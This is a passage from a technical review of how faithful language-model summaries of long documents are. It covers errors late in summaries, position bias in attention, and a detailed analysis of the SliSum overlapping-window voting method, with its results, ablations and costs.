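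Combining summaries of reordered inputs could reduce the effect of position, because every document gets a turn at the beginning and the end, but the model still merges the summaries without the source documents. Wan and colleagues describe using all possible orders. Five documents have 120 orders and ten have more than 3.6 million, so they must have used only some of them for DiverseSumm.

These results are a good reason not to split a text the model could easily summarise in one call. They are weaker evidence about books. Most of the inputs had five sections and fewer than 6,000 words, and GPT-4o was the only model tested. Wan and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't tune the prompts carefully and that better prompts might help more. Nobody checked the summaries by hand, and MiniCheck's balanced accuracy with this scoring method was only 63 percent on LongFormFact.

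### Errors towards the end of a summary

Where content falls in the summary can also matter. In *Hallucinate at the Last in Long Response Generation*, Yang, Yoon and colleagues (2025) examined which parts of a summary contain the most unsupported content. Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B, Qwen2.5 7B and GPT-4o mini summarised Wikipedia articles of 1,000 to 8,000 tokens. Short summaries had 100 to 200 words, and long ones could be up to 30 percent of the source's length, or about 2,400 tokens for the longest articles.

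A program split each summary into atomic claims, and an entailment model scored them against single source sentences, as in SummaC-ZS. Yang and colleagues then divided the summary into five equal parts and averaged the scores in each. Their measure of the final drop, which they call sensitivity, is:

sensitivity = 100 × (average of the first four parts − last part)

A positive number means that the end is less faithful than the rest. The table gives some of the results for long summaries.

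| Model | Source (tokens) | Part 1 | Part 2 | Part 3 | Part 4 | Part 5 | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1,000 | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 3.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4,000 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.64 | 6.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8,000 | 0.76 | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.61 | 10.8 |
| Mistral 7B | 1,000 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.0 |
| Mistral 7B | 4,000 | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.0 |
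| Mistral 7B | 8,000 | 0.87 | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.81 | 5.5 |

Across all eight source lengths, sensitivity averaged about 8 for Llama and less than 1 for Mistral. Qwen2.5 and GPT-4o mini behaved more like Llama. Llama's summaries of scientific papers, medical papers and government reports also got worse towards the end. In 45-sentence summaries of long medical papers, the score at the end fell below 0.5.

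Summary length seems to matter more than source length. In short summaries, the decline in faithfulness was about the same for articles of 1,000 and 8,000 tokens, and it was steeper in long summaries. Asking for a short summary may therefore produce a more faithful one, although it will omit more.

The scoring may exaggerate the decline. Like SummaC, it is less reliable for claims that rest on several sentences, and summaries often end with general statements that do. A final sentence such as "The closure left the town with worse emergency cover" could follow from the whole bridge passage and still get a low score.

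Yang and colleagues also considered whether all summaries might get less faithful towards the end because the most important material comes first. They compared Llama's summaries of news articles with summaries written by people. The human summaries' scores dipped in the middle and recovered, whereas Llama's fell below 0.6 in the last part. So the decline isn't a feature of all summaries, but the comparison can't rule out that Llama adds more concluding remarks than journalists do.

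### What "75 percent hallucinated" counts

Concluding remarks were common in a similar experiment with several documents at once. In *From Single to Multi*, Belem, Maekawa and colleagues (2024) gave five models two to ten news articles or conversations from SummHay and asked for a bulleted summary of what the documents contained on one subtopic. They then used GPT-4o mini to compare the bullet points with SummHay's list of the relevant facts in each document, called insights.

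Belem and colleagues report that up to 75 percent of the content of the summaries was hallucinated. They counted a bullet point as hallucinated if it matched no insight on the list. The 75 percent figure comes from the conversations, and the highest figure for news was 45 percent. A bullet point could fail to match because it was false, but also because it was about another subtopic, repeated an earlier point or was too general.

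The researchers checked more than 700 bullet points by hand to find out which of these had happened. In the news summaries, fabrications made up 0 to 9 percent of each model's errors, and subtly misrepresented details made up 9 to 37 percent. One bullet point could have several kinds of error. Most of the errors were bullet points that added nothing or ignored the instructions. Such a point can still be faithful, if unhelpful, when the document fully supports it. Belem and colleagues describe the models as fairly faithful to the input. They don't give the same breakdown for conversations, so the share of real hallucinations among the 75 percent is unclear.

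Another of their tests comes closer to measuring fabrication. They asked about subtopics that the documents didn't discuss and told the models to answer "No insights found" if nothing was relevant. GPT-4o still produced a summary in about 44 percent of cases and GPT-3.5 in about 79 percent.

After the third bullet point in a summary, later bullet points were less likely to match an insight. Among the first three, later ones were more likely to match, because models often opened with something general. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash also tended to finish with one or two takeaway messages, which would count as errors even if they were faithful. The result agrees with that of Yang and colleagues, but this may be partly because both counted the same harmless sentences as errors. Cutting each summary after its fifth bullet point raised a combined score for precision and recall by at most 2.5 points.

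Belem and colleagues also tried to trace errors to their source documents by searching for any stretch of 50 characters that a wrong bullet point shared with a document. For three of the five models, the matches were slightly more common in later documents. A bullet point that copies 50 characters from its source is more likely to be off topic than invented, so this result, too, mainly concerns which content the models select.

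### When merging helps with long summaries

Yang and colleagues tested four ways to prevent the drop at the end, using Llama 3.1 8B and Wikipedia articles of 7,000 tokens. The first was Chang and colleagues' version of hierarchical merging. The second, MInference, saves computation by skipping some of the comparisons between tokens. The third, LongWriter, is a version of Llama trained to produce long texts. The fourth, AdaCAD, gives the document more influence over which words the model selects where the document conflicts with what the model learned in training.

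| Method | Average of the first four parts | Last part | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B alone | 0.74 | 0.64 | 10.3 |
| Chunks and merging | 0.77 | 0.75 | 2.0 |
| MInference | 0.76 | 0.69 | 7.0 |
| LongWriter | 0.77 | 0.70 | 6.5 |
| AdaCAD | 0.80 | 0.64 | 15.8 |

Merging almost eliminated the drop. AdaCAD improved the first four parts of the summary and left the last unchanged, which gives it the worst sensitivity of the methods, although its average over the whole summary, 0.77, is the same as for merging. A method with low sensitivity spreads its errors evenly but doesn't necessarily make fewer of them.

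The success of merging here seems to contradict Wan and colleagues, who found that it made summaries less faithful. The two experiments used different models and checkers, but the main reason may be the length of the summaries. Wan and colleagues asked GPT-4o for between five and ten sentences on most collections, which left little room for faithfulness to decline towards the end, so merging could only add its own errors. Yang and colleagues asked a much smaller model for a long summary. When the source is split into chunks, the model generates several shorter texts before the final merge, and these may each be too short for errors to accumulate. An experiment that varied only the length of the summary could test this explanation.

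### Attention to the source and to the summary so far

Both kinds of position effect might come from attention, the weights that determine how much each earlier token influences the next one. The earlier tokens include the document and the summary so far.

*Position Bias Correction is Insufficient for One-Pass Attention Sorting* (2026) reviews the evidence on how models attend to their input. Hsieh and colleagues found in 2024 that tokens near the beginning and end of the input receive a lot of attention whether or not they are relevant. Other researchers found that the first tokens receive attention even when they mean little.

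Hsieh and colleagues also tried to correct the bias. *Information Representation Fairness in Long-Document Embeddings* (2026) explains that they moved a meaningless piece of text through the input and measured how much attention it received in each position. Because the text never changed, any differences had to come from position. They subtracted these differences from the attention given to real passages, and reported that models made better use of long inputs. This is stronger evidence than a correlation because it changes the suspected cause, but it concerns the use of long inputs in general and doesn't show that the same correction makes summaries more faithful.

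In *Attention Flows*, Hicke, Hamilton and colleagues (2026) measured Qwen 3.5 9B's attention as it summarised four novels. For each sentence it generated, they checked whether the chapter that received the most attention was one the sentence described. This was true of 63 percent of sentences. Under the better of two prompts, the figure was 95 percent for *Carmilla*, which has 17 chapters, and 33 percent for *Rookwood*, which has 51. Hicke and colleagues infer that the model has more trouble finding the right chapter in longer books. But a chance match is also less likely when there are more chapters, and *Kim*, with 15 chapters, reached only 70 percent, so length can't be the only factor.

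Yang and colleagues propose that errors late in a summary occur because the model relies more and more on its own earlier output and less on the document. In most of their models, attention shifted towards the generated text as the summary grew. In Llama, the last sentence was associated with nearly four times as much attention as the first or middle one, while Mistral, which had almost no drop in faithfulness, showed no such difference. This contrast fits the theory, but it is based on only two models, and nobody changed the attention to see whether the errors went away.

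Models that describe images show a similar pattern. *From Token Correction to Claim Admission* (2026) reports on 1,500 captions by LLaVA-1.5, an old model. Of the objects mentioned in the first claim of a caption, 4 percent weren't in the image. The share rose to 7 percent in the second claim, 10 percent in the third and 18 percent from the fourth on.

Length alone may not explain this. *Why LVLMs Are More Prone to Hallucinations in Longer Responses* (2025) reports that hallucinations appeared earlier in the response when images were cropped to about a third of their area, or when the prompt included two sentences of description and asked for further details. One reading is that models make things up when they run out of obvious things to describe, and that both changes make them run out sooner.

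*How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (2025) calls this hypothesis "facts exhaustion" and lists two alternatives, that early errors lead to later ones and that a longer text is harder to keep track of. The paper is about answers from a model's own knowledge, but exhaustion could also affect summaries. A model that has to fill 45 sentences will use the main points early and then turn to minor details, which are easier to get wrong. The models in Belem and colleagues' study likewise padded their lists with general remarks and material on other subtopics. If exhaustion is the main cause, asking for a shorter summary should help more than adjusting the model's attention.

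### Position effects in newer models

In question answering, the answer's position in the input matters much less than it did with older models. Earlier research found that GPT-3.5's accuracy fell by more than 20 points when the answer was in the middle. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, gave models a question and 20 documents, one of which contained the answer, and moved that document between five positions. In English, the gap in accuracy between the best and worst positions was 2.1 points for GPT-5.2, 2.7 for DeepSeek-V4 and 6.8 for Qwen3-1.7B, a very small model. There were 500 questions, so two points is about ten answers.

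Most of the models still did slightly better when the answer was at the beginning or end. The gap was often larger in other languages. For DeepSeek-V4 in Arabic, for example, it was 6.2 points. When models reasoned at length before answering, the answer's position made almost no difference. But the other 19 documents were irrelevant and chosen at random, and finding one useful document among them is much easier than deciding what in a whole report belongs in a summary.

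Experiments on the order of news articles give mixed results. *Input Order Shapes LLM Semantic Alignment in Multi-Document Summarization* (2025) found that summaries are closer in meaning to the article that comes first. *When Bigger Isn't Better* (2026) found that changing the order typically moved ROUGE-1 by less than 0.02 for Gemma 3 and Llama 3 models, and concluded that these models are now quite robust to position. But ROUGE could easily miss a change in emphasis or a wrong number.

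Position effects are clearer in summaries of books. *Towards a Holistic and Automated Evaluation Framework for Multi-Level Comprehension of LLMs* (Deng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested models from 2024 on writing summaries that answered questions about 16 recent novels. The models included fewer of the relevant facts that came between 20 and 80 percent of the way through a book. The share of fine details included fell by up to 10 percentage points, and larger models were affected at least as much as smaller ones.

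Hicke and colleagues tested newer models, including GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 150 older novels. They matched each summary sentence to the chapters it described and compared the results with plot summaries from Wikipedia. The models' summaries gave more weight to the end of the book than Wikipedia's did. On a measure of skew, where 0 is balanced and a negative score means more weight on the second half, Wikipedia's summaries scored −0.06, while GPT 5.4's and Gemini 3.1 Pro's both scored −0.19. The average sentence by these two models described a point 57 percent of the way through the book, compared with 54 percent for Wikipedia.

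The tilt was stronger when the models received the full text (−0.18 on average) than when they had only the title and author (−0.02), so it seems to come from processing the text and not from what the models memorized about famous novels. GPT 5.4 skipped 17 percent of chapters, fewer than the 22 percent that Wikipedia's summaries skipped, so the tilt doesn't mean that the models ignore the middle. The remaining bias in these models looks more like the emphasis on endings that readers noticed in Claude 3 Opus's summaries for *FABLES* than like a U-shaped curve.

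Hicke and colleagues measured coverage, and a summary that dwells on the ending can still be faithful. There is some evidence on how faithfulness varies with document length, but less on how it varies with position in the document. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) compares human and model summaries of scientific papers. The human summaries scored higher on faithfulness, by 0.26 points for the shortest third of the papers and 0.57 for the longest third. Neglect of the middle could partly explain the wider gap, but longer papers also contain more results to confuse and more conditions to leave out.

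## Overlapping windows and a majority vote: the SliSum method

If a model makes the best use of text at the beginning of its input, one remedy is to divide the document into overlapping windows so that every passage appears near the beginning of one. SliSum, a method Li, Li and Zhang (2024) introduced in *Improving Faithfulness of Large Language Models in Summarization*, summarizes each window and then uses a vote to keep only what several of the local summaries have in common.

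Other researchers had already used sliding windows for meetings. In *A Sliding-Window Approach to Automatic Creation of Meeting Minutes*, Koay, Roustai and colleagues (2021) ran the summarising model BART on transcripts in windows of 1,024 tokens that moved 128 tokens at a time, so it covered each remark eight times. The program then put every remark that supported at least one window's summary into the minutes, without taking a vote. The minutes contained only the speakers' own words, so BART couldn't add false statements to them, but raters judged 62 percent of the selected remarks irrelevant. In *Dynamic Sliding Window for Meeting Summarization*, Liu and Chen (2021) trained a model to predict where the next window should start, which raised ROUGE-1 from 50.0 with a fixed window to 52.8.

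SliSum differs from both in treating a statement that appears in several local summaries as more likely to be faithful, and more important, than one that appears once.

### How SliSum selects its sentences

The two main settings are the window length Lw and the step Ls, both in words. Windows start and end at sentence boundaries, so the real lengths vary a little. Away from the ends of the document, the model summarises each passage K times, where

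K = Lw ÷ Ls

For scientific papers, Li and colleagues used windows of 750 words and steps of 150, so K is 5. For news articles, they used windows of 150 words and steps of 50, so K is 3. The model summarises the first and last few windows more than once so that the beginning and end of the document also get K summaries. The prompt is "Summarize the above article."

With the settings for scientific papers, if the passage about Harle Bridge begins at word 7,500 of the council's report, five windows contain it. Suppose each local summary has one (invented) sentence about the closure:

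| Window starts at word | Sentence | Distance from the first sentence |
|---|---|---|
| 6,900 | Harle Bridge closed in March because of cracks in two piers. | 0 |
| 7,050 | Harle Bridge closed in March because of cracks in eleven piers. | 0.09 |
| 7,200 | Harle Bridge closed in March after inspectors found cracks in two piers. | 0.22 |
| 7,350 | Cracks in two of its piers closed Harle Bridge in March. | 0.09 |
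| 7,500 | Inspectors shut the crossing at Harle after discovering damage to a pair of supports. | 0.84 |

The program now has to work out which sentences are about the same event. It measures the distance between two sentences by the words they share:

distance = 1 − ROUGE-1 F1

The first two sentences have 11 words each and share 10, so their ROUGE-1 F1 is 20 ÷ 22, or 0.91, and the distance is 0.09.

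**Clustering.** DBSCAN, an algorithm from 1996, groups the sentences. It forms a cluster when at least MinPts sentences, including the sentence itself, lie within a distance ε of a given sentence. Li and colleagues set ε to 0.25 throughout and MinPts to 3 for scientific papers and 2 for news. The first four sentences in the table form a cluster. The second and third are 0.30 apart, but DBSCAN links them through the first, which is within 0.25 of both.

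**Filtering.** The program discards every sentence that belongs to no cluster, including the last one in the table. That sentence is faithful, but it is worded too differently from the others.

**Sorting by meaning.** The program gives each cluster to the same model that generated the summaries and asks it to group the sentences that state the same facts. Here the model should put the three sentences about two cracked piers in one group and the single sentence about eleven in another.

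In the voting step, the program selects the largest group and keeps the latest sentence in it. Here, that sentence comes from the window that starts at word 7,350. If two groups tie for largest, the program selects the one with the latest sentence.

To join the winning sentences, the model puts them in the order of the source and adds connecting words. The prompt includes an instruction not to change the sentences' meaning.

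Li and colleagues describe the filter slightly inconsistently. They require a statement to be in "at least" MinPts local summaries, but also write that a cluster's size must exceed MinPts. They must mean "at least", because they report results for MinPts = 5 with K = 5, and a cluster normally has no more than K sentences.

Taking the latest sentence makes sense if models are most faithful to the beginning of their input, because the later a window starts, the nearer the passage is to the window's beginning. But the model also wrote that sentence with the least text from before the passage, which is where a document usually explains who people are and what "it" refers to.

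### Working through the Shandong example

The main figure in the SliSum paper shows the method at work on an article about Shandong, a province in eastern China. According to the article, Shandong's position on ancient and modern trade routes helped to establish it as an economic centre. Three windows produce three statements about this:

- window 1: "Shandong was the economic center of ancient China."
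- window 2: "Its location at trade crossroads has made it an economic hub."
- window 3: "Its strategic location at trade crossroads has made it an economic center."

The first statement is unfaithful because the article doesn't describe Shandong as *the* centre of ancient China's economy. In the figure, all three statements are in one cluster. The model separates the first from the other two, and it loses the vote two to one.

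With Li and colleagues' settings, this vote would never take place, because DBSCAN would discard the false statement as noise before the model had compared any meanings. The distance threshold is 0.25. The second and third statements have 11 and 12 words and share 10, so the distance between them is 1 − 20/23, or 0.13. The first statement, which is the false one, has eight words and shares only "economic" and "center" with the third, so the distance between them is 1 − 4/20, or 0.80. Its distance from the second is 0.89.

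The two good statements might not be kept either. The figure cuts the second one off at a comma, but in the local summary the sentence goes on to mention growth, population and the size of the economy. The full sentence has 28 words and is about 0.50 from the third statement. SliSum works with whole sentences, so none of the three statements would have a neighbour within the threshold, and the summary would omit the point. The figure also groups two statements about Shandong's religious importance that are about 0.47 apart.

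Another example from Li and colleagues has the same problem. One local summary attributes Albert Einstein's Nobel Prize to the philosophy of science, and the next correctly attributes it to the law of the photoelectric effect. The two sentences are about 0.46 apart.

These examples may be simplified, but Li and colleagues also measured the distances between statements about the same event in each of their four datasets. The averages ranged from 0.246 to 0.257, almost exactly the threshold, so a large share of the pairs must be too far apart to count as neighbours. DBSCAN can connect some of these pairs through a third sentence, but each event has at most five sentences, so few could provide that link.

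The filter therefore probably removes more errors than the vote does, without comparing meanings. It discards any statement that the model didn't phrase in nearly the same way several times. This often removes false statements, but it also removes true ones that are worded unusually. The vote matters when a false sentence is almost identical to a true one, as with "two" and "eleven" piers. These errors are serious, so the vote may still be worth having even if it rarely changes the result.

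### Results on 400 documents

Li and colleagues tested SliSum with three models from 2023 on 100 documents from each of four datasets. CNN/DM and XSum contain news articles, while arXiv and PubMed contain scientific papers. The table shows FactCC scores for each model alone and with SliSum.

| Model | CNN/DM | XSum | arXiv | PubMed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 13B | 49.5 → 54.8 | 22.6 → 27.8 | 47.3 → 66.4 | 58.4 → 72.5 |
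| Claude 2 | 53.0 → 60.3 | 24.4 → 27.2 | 64.3 → 77.4 | 71.2 → 81.3 |
| GPT-3.5 | 51.6 → 58.3 | 26.7 → 28.6 | 64.6 → 70.8 | 67.3 → 81.7 |

Every score rose, and most rose more on the scientific papers than on the news. SummaC scores followed a similar pattern, rising from 61.6 to 75.3 for Claude 2 on arXiv. ROUGE-1 also improved in every case, so SliSum didn't raise its faithfulness scores by producing summaries that had little in common with the references.

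The SliSum paper also compares the method with a form of incremental updating that used 750-word chunks. With GPT-3.5, updating scored 65.9 on arXiv and 72.4 on PubMed, better than GPT-3.5 alone but well below SliSum.

Li and colleagues grouped news articles by length, from 500 to 3,000 words, with 25 articles in each group, to separate the effect of length from that of subject. For CNN/DM articles between 1,000 and 3,000 words, GPT-3.5's FactCC score kept falling as length increased when the model summarised each article in one pass, but stayed about level when it used SliSum.

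These gains are large compared with the few points that often separate methods, but they depend on automatic scores. Nobody checked the summaries by hand, and both FactCC and SummaC have known weaknesses on texts longer than the news stories they were designed for. The same comparison also shows how loosely the scores are tied to faithfulness. Lodoss, a trained system that only copies sentences from the source, scored 68.4 on FactCC for arXiv and 77.2 for PubMed. Claude 2 with SliSum scored higher on both datasets. Copied sentences can mislead when they lose their context, but it is hard to believe that Claude 2's rewritten sentences were more faithful than sentences taken directly from the papers.

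SliSum may also score higher on these metrics for a reason unrelated to errors. When several local summaries word a statement similarly, the wording often comes from the source. A filter that requires similar wording would then favour sentences close to the source text, which checkers tend to rate as faithful more often.

LLaMA 2's 19-point gain on arXiv, the largest in the table, may have another cause. Its context window holds only 4,096 tokens, too few for a typical arXiv paper, so SliSum probably gave it text that wouldn't have fit in a single pass. This doesn't explain the 13-point gain of Claude 2, whose context window had room for the whole paper.

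### The contributions of overlap, voting and filtering

SliSum changes several things at once. To separate them, Li and colleagues ran versions of the method with GPT-3.5 on PubMed.

| Input | Summaries of each part | Vote | ROUGE-1 | FactCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole paper | 1 | No | 44.0 | 67.3 |
| Whole paper | K | Yes | 44.8 | 70.4 |
| Windows without overlap | K | Yes | 47.4 | 74.4 |
| Overlapping windows | K | Yes | 51.1 | 81.7 |

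Summarising the whole paper repeatedly and voting on the results gained 3 points. Cutting the paper into windows added 4 more, and making the windows overlap added another 7. The last two rows are the most informative comparison because both versions summarised every part K times and filtered the results in the same way, but without overlap the model received the same input each time. Repetition seems to be considerably more useful when the surrounding text changes.

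Without the filter and the vote, overlap makes summaries less faithful instead of more. Li and colleagues replaced both steps with an ordinary merge, in which the model writes one summary from all the local ones. Overlapping windows then scored lower on FactCC than windows without overlap on all four datasets. Summarizing each passage more times produces more contradictions, and the merging model has to resolve them without the source.

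A small test with GPT-4o mini, reported in *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025), suggests the same conclusion. Overlapping windows followed by a merging prompt scored 84.2 for factual consistency, and reading the full text once scored 85.4. The difference is too small to mean much by itself.

SliSum also draws more evenly on the source. The table shows where the sentences of GPT-3.5's summaries came from, as percentages.

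| Dataset | Input | Words 1–1,000 | 1,001–2,000 | 2,001–3,000 | After 3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv | Whole paper | 39.3 | 24.6 | 13.6 | 22.5 |
| arXiv | Overlapping windows | 29.6 | 26.5 | 18.8 | 25.1 |
| PubMed | Whole paper | 41.8 | 14.7 | 11.3 | 32.1 |
| PubMed | Overlapping windows | 33.0 | 21.6 | 18.3 | 27.2 |

On PubMed, the share of the summary drawn from words 1,001 to 3,000 rose from 26 to 40 percent. Whether a more even summary is better depends on the document. The first thousand words of a scientific paper often include an abstract, which deserves more space than its length suggests. Since ROUGE-1 also rose, the extra material from the middle was probably somewhat useful.

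The experiment that reveals most about the filter varies MinPts. Li and colleagues did this on smaller samples of 25 papers.

| MinPts | arXiv ROUGE-1 | arXiv FactCC | PubMed ROUGE-1 | PubMed FactCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35.5 | 59.4 | 37.6 | 63.8 |
| 2 | 41.5 | 65.9 | 43.2 | 71.5 |
| 3 | 48.6 | 71.4 | 51.4 | 81.6 |
| 4 | 43.2 | 75.1 | 45.6 | 83.7 |
| 5 | 29.4 | 76.3 | 32.7 | 83.9 |

When MinPts is 1, no cluster is too small to keep, so only the vote can remove errors. The FactCC scores are then lower than those of GPT-3.5 alone in the main experiment (64.6 and 67.3), although the samples differ. Raising MinPts to 3 adds 12 points on arXiv and 18 on PubMed, with the vote used at both settings. Most of the improvement therefore comes from discarding statements that the model didn't repeat, which agrees with the distances in the Shandong example.

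Raising MinPts above 3 improves faithfulness a little more but sharply lowers ROUGE-1. On arXiv, going from 3 to 5 raises FactCC by 5 points and lowers ROUGE-1 by 19. With MinPts at 5, a summary contains only what all five windows produced in similar words, and it leaves out much of what a person would include.

A fact that the model includes most of the time is almost certain to pass the filter, while one that it includes somewhat less than half the time is usually dropped, however important it is to the hospital. Suppose each of the five windows that contain the bridge passage has a 40 percent chance of producing a sentence about the flooding ford, independently of the others and in similar words. The chance that at least one does is 92 percent, but the chance that at least three do, as SliSum requires, is only 32 percent. The chance that all five do is 1 percent. If each window had an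 80 percent chance of mentioning the ford, the chance of at least three mentions would be 94 percent.

The filter can also undermine the purpose of overlapping windows. Koay and colleagues found that, when summarizing meetings, BART drew mostly on the first fifth of a 1,024-token window. If a model did the same with SliSum, each passage would be near the beginning of only one of the five windows that contain it. It would then appear in only one local summary, and the filter would discard it for lack of support. Koay and colleagues avoided this problem by accepting a remark even if it was selected from only one window. SliSum needs a model that still selects a passage when it is in the middle of a 750-word window.

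Li and colleagues also varied K and the window length. Raising K from 1 to 5 improved FactCC by about 10 percent, but raising it from 5 to 10 made little difference. Longer windows helped only up to about 750 words. Li and colleagues used these results and the MinPts experiment to choose their settings, so the best scores may slightly overstate how well the method works on other kinds of documents.

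### Running time and the break-even length

SliSum makes many short calls, which can take less computation than one long call. A typical language model compares every token with the tokens before it, so reading a document of length L in one pass takes computation roughly proportional to L².

By Li and colleagues' count, SliSum has the model summarise L/Ls + (K − 1)² windows, where the second term covers the repeated summaries at both ends. Each window costs Lw². Since Lw = K × Ls, the total is:

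K × Lw × L + (K − 1)² × Lw²

This grows in proportion to L, so SliSum must eventually become cheaper than a single pass. Setting the total equal to L² gives the break-even length:

L = K × Lw × ½ × [1 + √(1 + 4(K − 1)²/K²)]

For K = 5, the break-even length is about 1.44 × K × Lw, or 5,400 words with 750-word windows. Li and colleagues give the factor as 1.36, which would make the break-even length 5,100 words. For K = 3, the factor is 1.33, so the break-even length for news articles is 600 words.

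In practice, SliSum took longer on every dataset. The table shows how many minutes LLaMA 2 needed for 100 documents.

| Dataset | LLaMA 2 alone | With SliSum | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN/DM | 1.78 | 3.41 | 1.9 |
| XSum | 1.06 | 2.27 | 2.1 |
| arXiv | 11.83 | 17.68 | 1.5 |
| PubMed | 7.19 | 11.75 | 1.6 |

The equation covers only reading the source. The model also has to write every local summary, sort the clusters and join the winning sentences, and generating text is slow. The ratio is lower for the scientific papers, as the theory predicts, but still well above 1. The arXiv times for the model alone may also be for shortened papers, because LLaMA 2 has a small context window.

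The saving disappears for anyone who pays by the token. For the council's 12,000-word report, SliSum would make 96 summarising calls. By the formula, these take well under half the computation of a single pass (54 million units against 144 million), but their input totals 72,000 words, so a customer would pay for six times as much input, plus all the local summaries. The calls don't depend on each other, so the program can make them at the same time and the user needn't wait long.

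### When repetition is good evidence

The idea behind the vote comes from work on reasoning. In 2022, Wang and colleagues had models solve each problem several times and took the most common final answer, a method they called self-consistency. *Universal Self-Consistency for Large Language Model Generation* (Chen, Aksitov and colleagues, 2023) reports that self-consistency raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM 2 on school mathematics problems from 85.7 to 90.4 percent.

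Votes are easy to count when answers are numbers, but two summaries are almost never identical. Chen and colleagues therefore gave a model eight drafts and asked it to select the one most consistent with the rest. For long government reports, this raised ROUGE-1 from 38.8 to 40.2. Asking for the most detailed draft instead raised it to 42.4, so consistency wasn't the best criterion for that score. SliSum votes on sentences instead of whole summaries, so the final text can combine good sentences from different attempts.

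A majority vote can remove errors that vary from one attempt to the next. Suppose each local summary has a 20 percent chance of getting a claim wrong, and the wrong summaries all make the same mistake. If the errors are independent, at least three of five summaries will be wrong only 5.8 percent of the time. If half of the errors are systematic, so that the model gets 10 percent of claims wrong on every attempt, the vote leaves 11 percent of claims wrong. If all the errors are systematic, it leaves 20 percent, and all five summaries agree on each false claim.

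More attempts can't solve this, because when a model's most likely answer is wrong, extra samples only strengthen the wrong vote, as *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) points out. *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* (2026) describes how every sample in a set can choose the same plausible wrong option on a multiple-choice test. The controlling father in Mixtral's summary of *Divine Rivals* could be a wrong answer of this sort. Overgeneralising is another likely case, because five attempts by a model that broadens most narrow conclusions, as LLaMA 3.3 did, would mostly agree on the broad version.

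Byerly and Khashabi (2024), in *Self-Consistency Falls Short! The Adverse Effects of Positional Bias on Long-Context Problems*, tested repeated sampling on long inputs. Eight models answered questions about long texts or summarised them, eight times each. In 53 of 56 combinations of model and dataset, combining the attempts did not significantly improve the results. For summaries, ROUGE fell significantly in 19 of 24 cases. Scores from a GPT-4o judge fell significantly in 5 and never rose significantly.

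Some of that decline may come from the drafts rather than the voting. Byerly and Khashabi generated the eight drafts at a temperature of 1.0 and compared the result with the model's single most likely output. Drafts generated at that temperature could be worse than the most likely output, and for summaries the judge could only choose among them.

Stronger evidence comes from another experiment, in which Byerly and Khashabi gave models 30 documents and asked which one contained the answer to a question. When the right document was near the end, all eight attempts were wrong in nearly 60 percent of cases, and no vote could have recovered the right answer in those cases. Since the effect depended on position, they suggest using self-consistency with small amounts of retrieved text, where it still works. SliSum's short windows are similar to what they suggest. Its ablation also fits their findings,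 because voting helped least when the model had the whole paper.

Short windows bring back the problem of missing context, though, and a vote can make it worse. For example, the council's report introduces Ruth Marsh as the county engineer some way before it mentions that "Marsh" asked for a ban on lorries. With SliSum's settings, five windows contain the request. Four of them also contain the introduction if it comes 150 words earlier, but only two do at 450 words, and none at 750. Once the gap exceeds about 300 words, most of the five windows lack the introduction. If the summaries of those windows all say "Councillor Marsh", the wrong version wins the vote.

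One advantage Li and colleagues give for overlapping windows is that those covering a segment span 1,350 words in total, compared with 750 for separate windows. But each call contains at most 750 of those words, and the vote only compares the resulting sentences, so it can't combine clues from different windows.

Better models may have more errors that a vote can't remove. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) asked Qwen and Llama models of different sizes factual questions, then sampled 15 more answers to each question a model got wrong. Errors that varied between samples became much rarer as models grew, while errors that every sample repeated stayed about as common or became slightly more so. Looking for disagreement among the samples detected the repeated errors no better than guessing. The models answered from memory, without a document, so the proportions will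 be different for summaries. The study is still a reason to doubt that SliSum would improve today's models as much as it improved those of 2023.

Models can agree unanimously on a wrong answer to a medical question. According to *Unanimously Wrong* (2026), when all eight first-round answers agreed, they were wrong 13 to 22 percent of the time on three standard tests, and 79 percent of the time on a much harder one. Instructing the models to play devil's advocate changed none of 746 unanimous verdicts. Adding retrieved evidence against the answer overturned 14 to 27 percent of the wrong verdicts and only 3 to 6 percent of the right ones. The evidence therefore exposed some errors that repetition couldn't, but most of the wrong verdicts remained unchanged.

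Using several models should help, since different models make different mistakes. Tan and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B repeated the same error on only 9.6 percent of the questions on which Qwen2.5 14B repeated an error. In *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), four models from different families were unanimously wrong on 6 of 198 hard science problems and none of 530 mathematics problems. Li and colleagues ran all of SliSum with one model at a time, but the method also allows different windows to go to different models. The models would probably phrase their sentences differently, so a threshold based on shared words would have to be looser.

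### Agreement compared with the source

SliSum never checks its chosen sentences against the document. In *Enhancing Factuality through Consensus and Consistency in Summarization*, Soetedjo, Sakai and colleagues (2026) roughly tested how much this matters, though only for short news articles and older summarising models. Their program generates 16 candidate summaries and selects one, either because it agrees with 64 other drafts or because it scores well against the source. The table shows results for CNN/DM on two input-based metrics, UniEval and FIZZ, neither of which was used to select the summaries in these rows.

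| Selection | UniEval | FIZZ |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4 | 39.4 |
| Agreement with other drafts | 81.4 | 47.3 |
| Score against the source | 85.2 | 55.8 |

Agreement helped on one metric and made no difference on the other, while comparison with the source helped on both. When the program generated the candidates by a different method, selection by agreement lowered the FIZZ score from 68.4 to 60.6. Both metrics compare summaries with the source, which favours selection by comparison with the source. Agreement did better on a metric that compares summaries with human-written ones, but Soetedjo and colleagues had also used that metric to measure agreement. They got their best overall results by combining the two signals.

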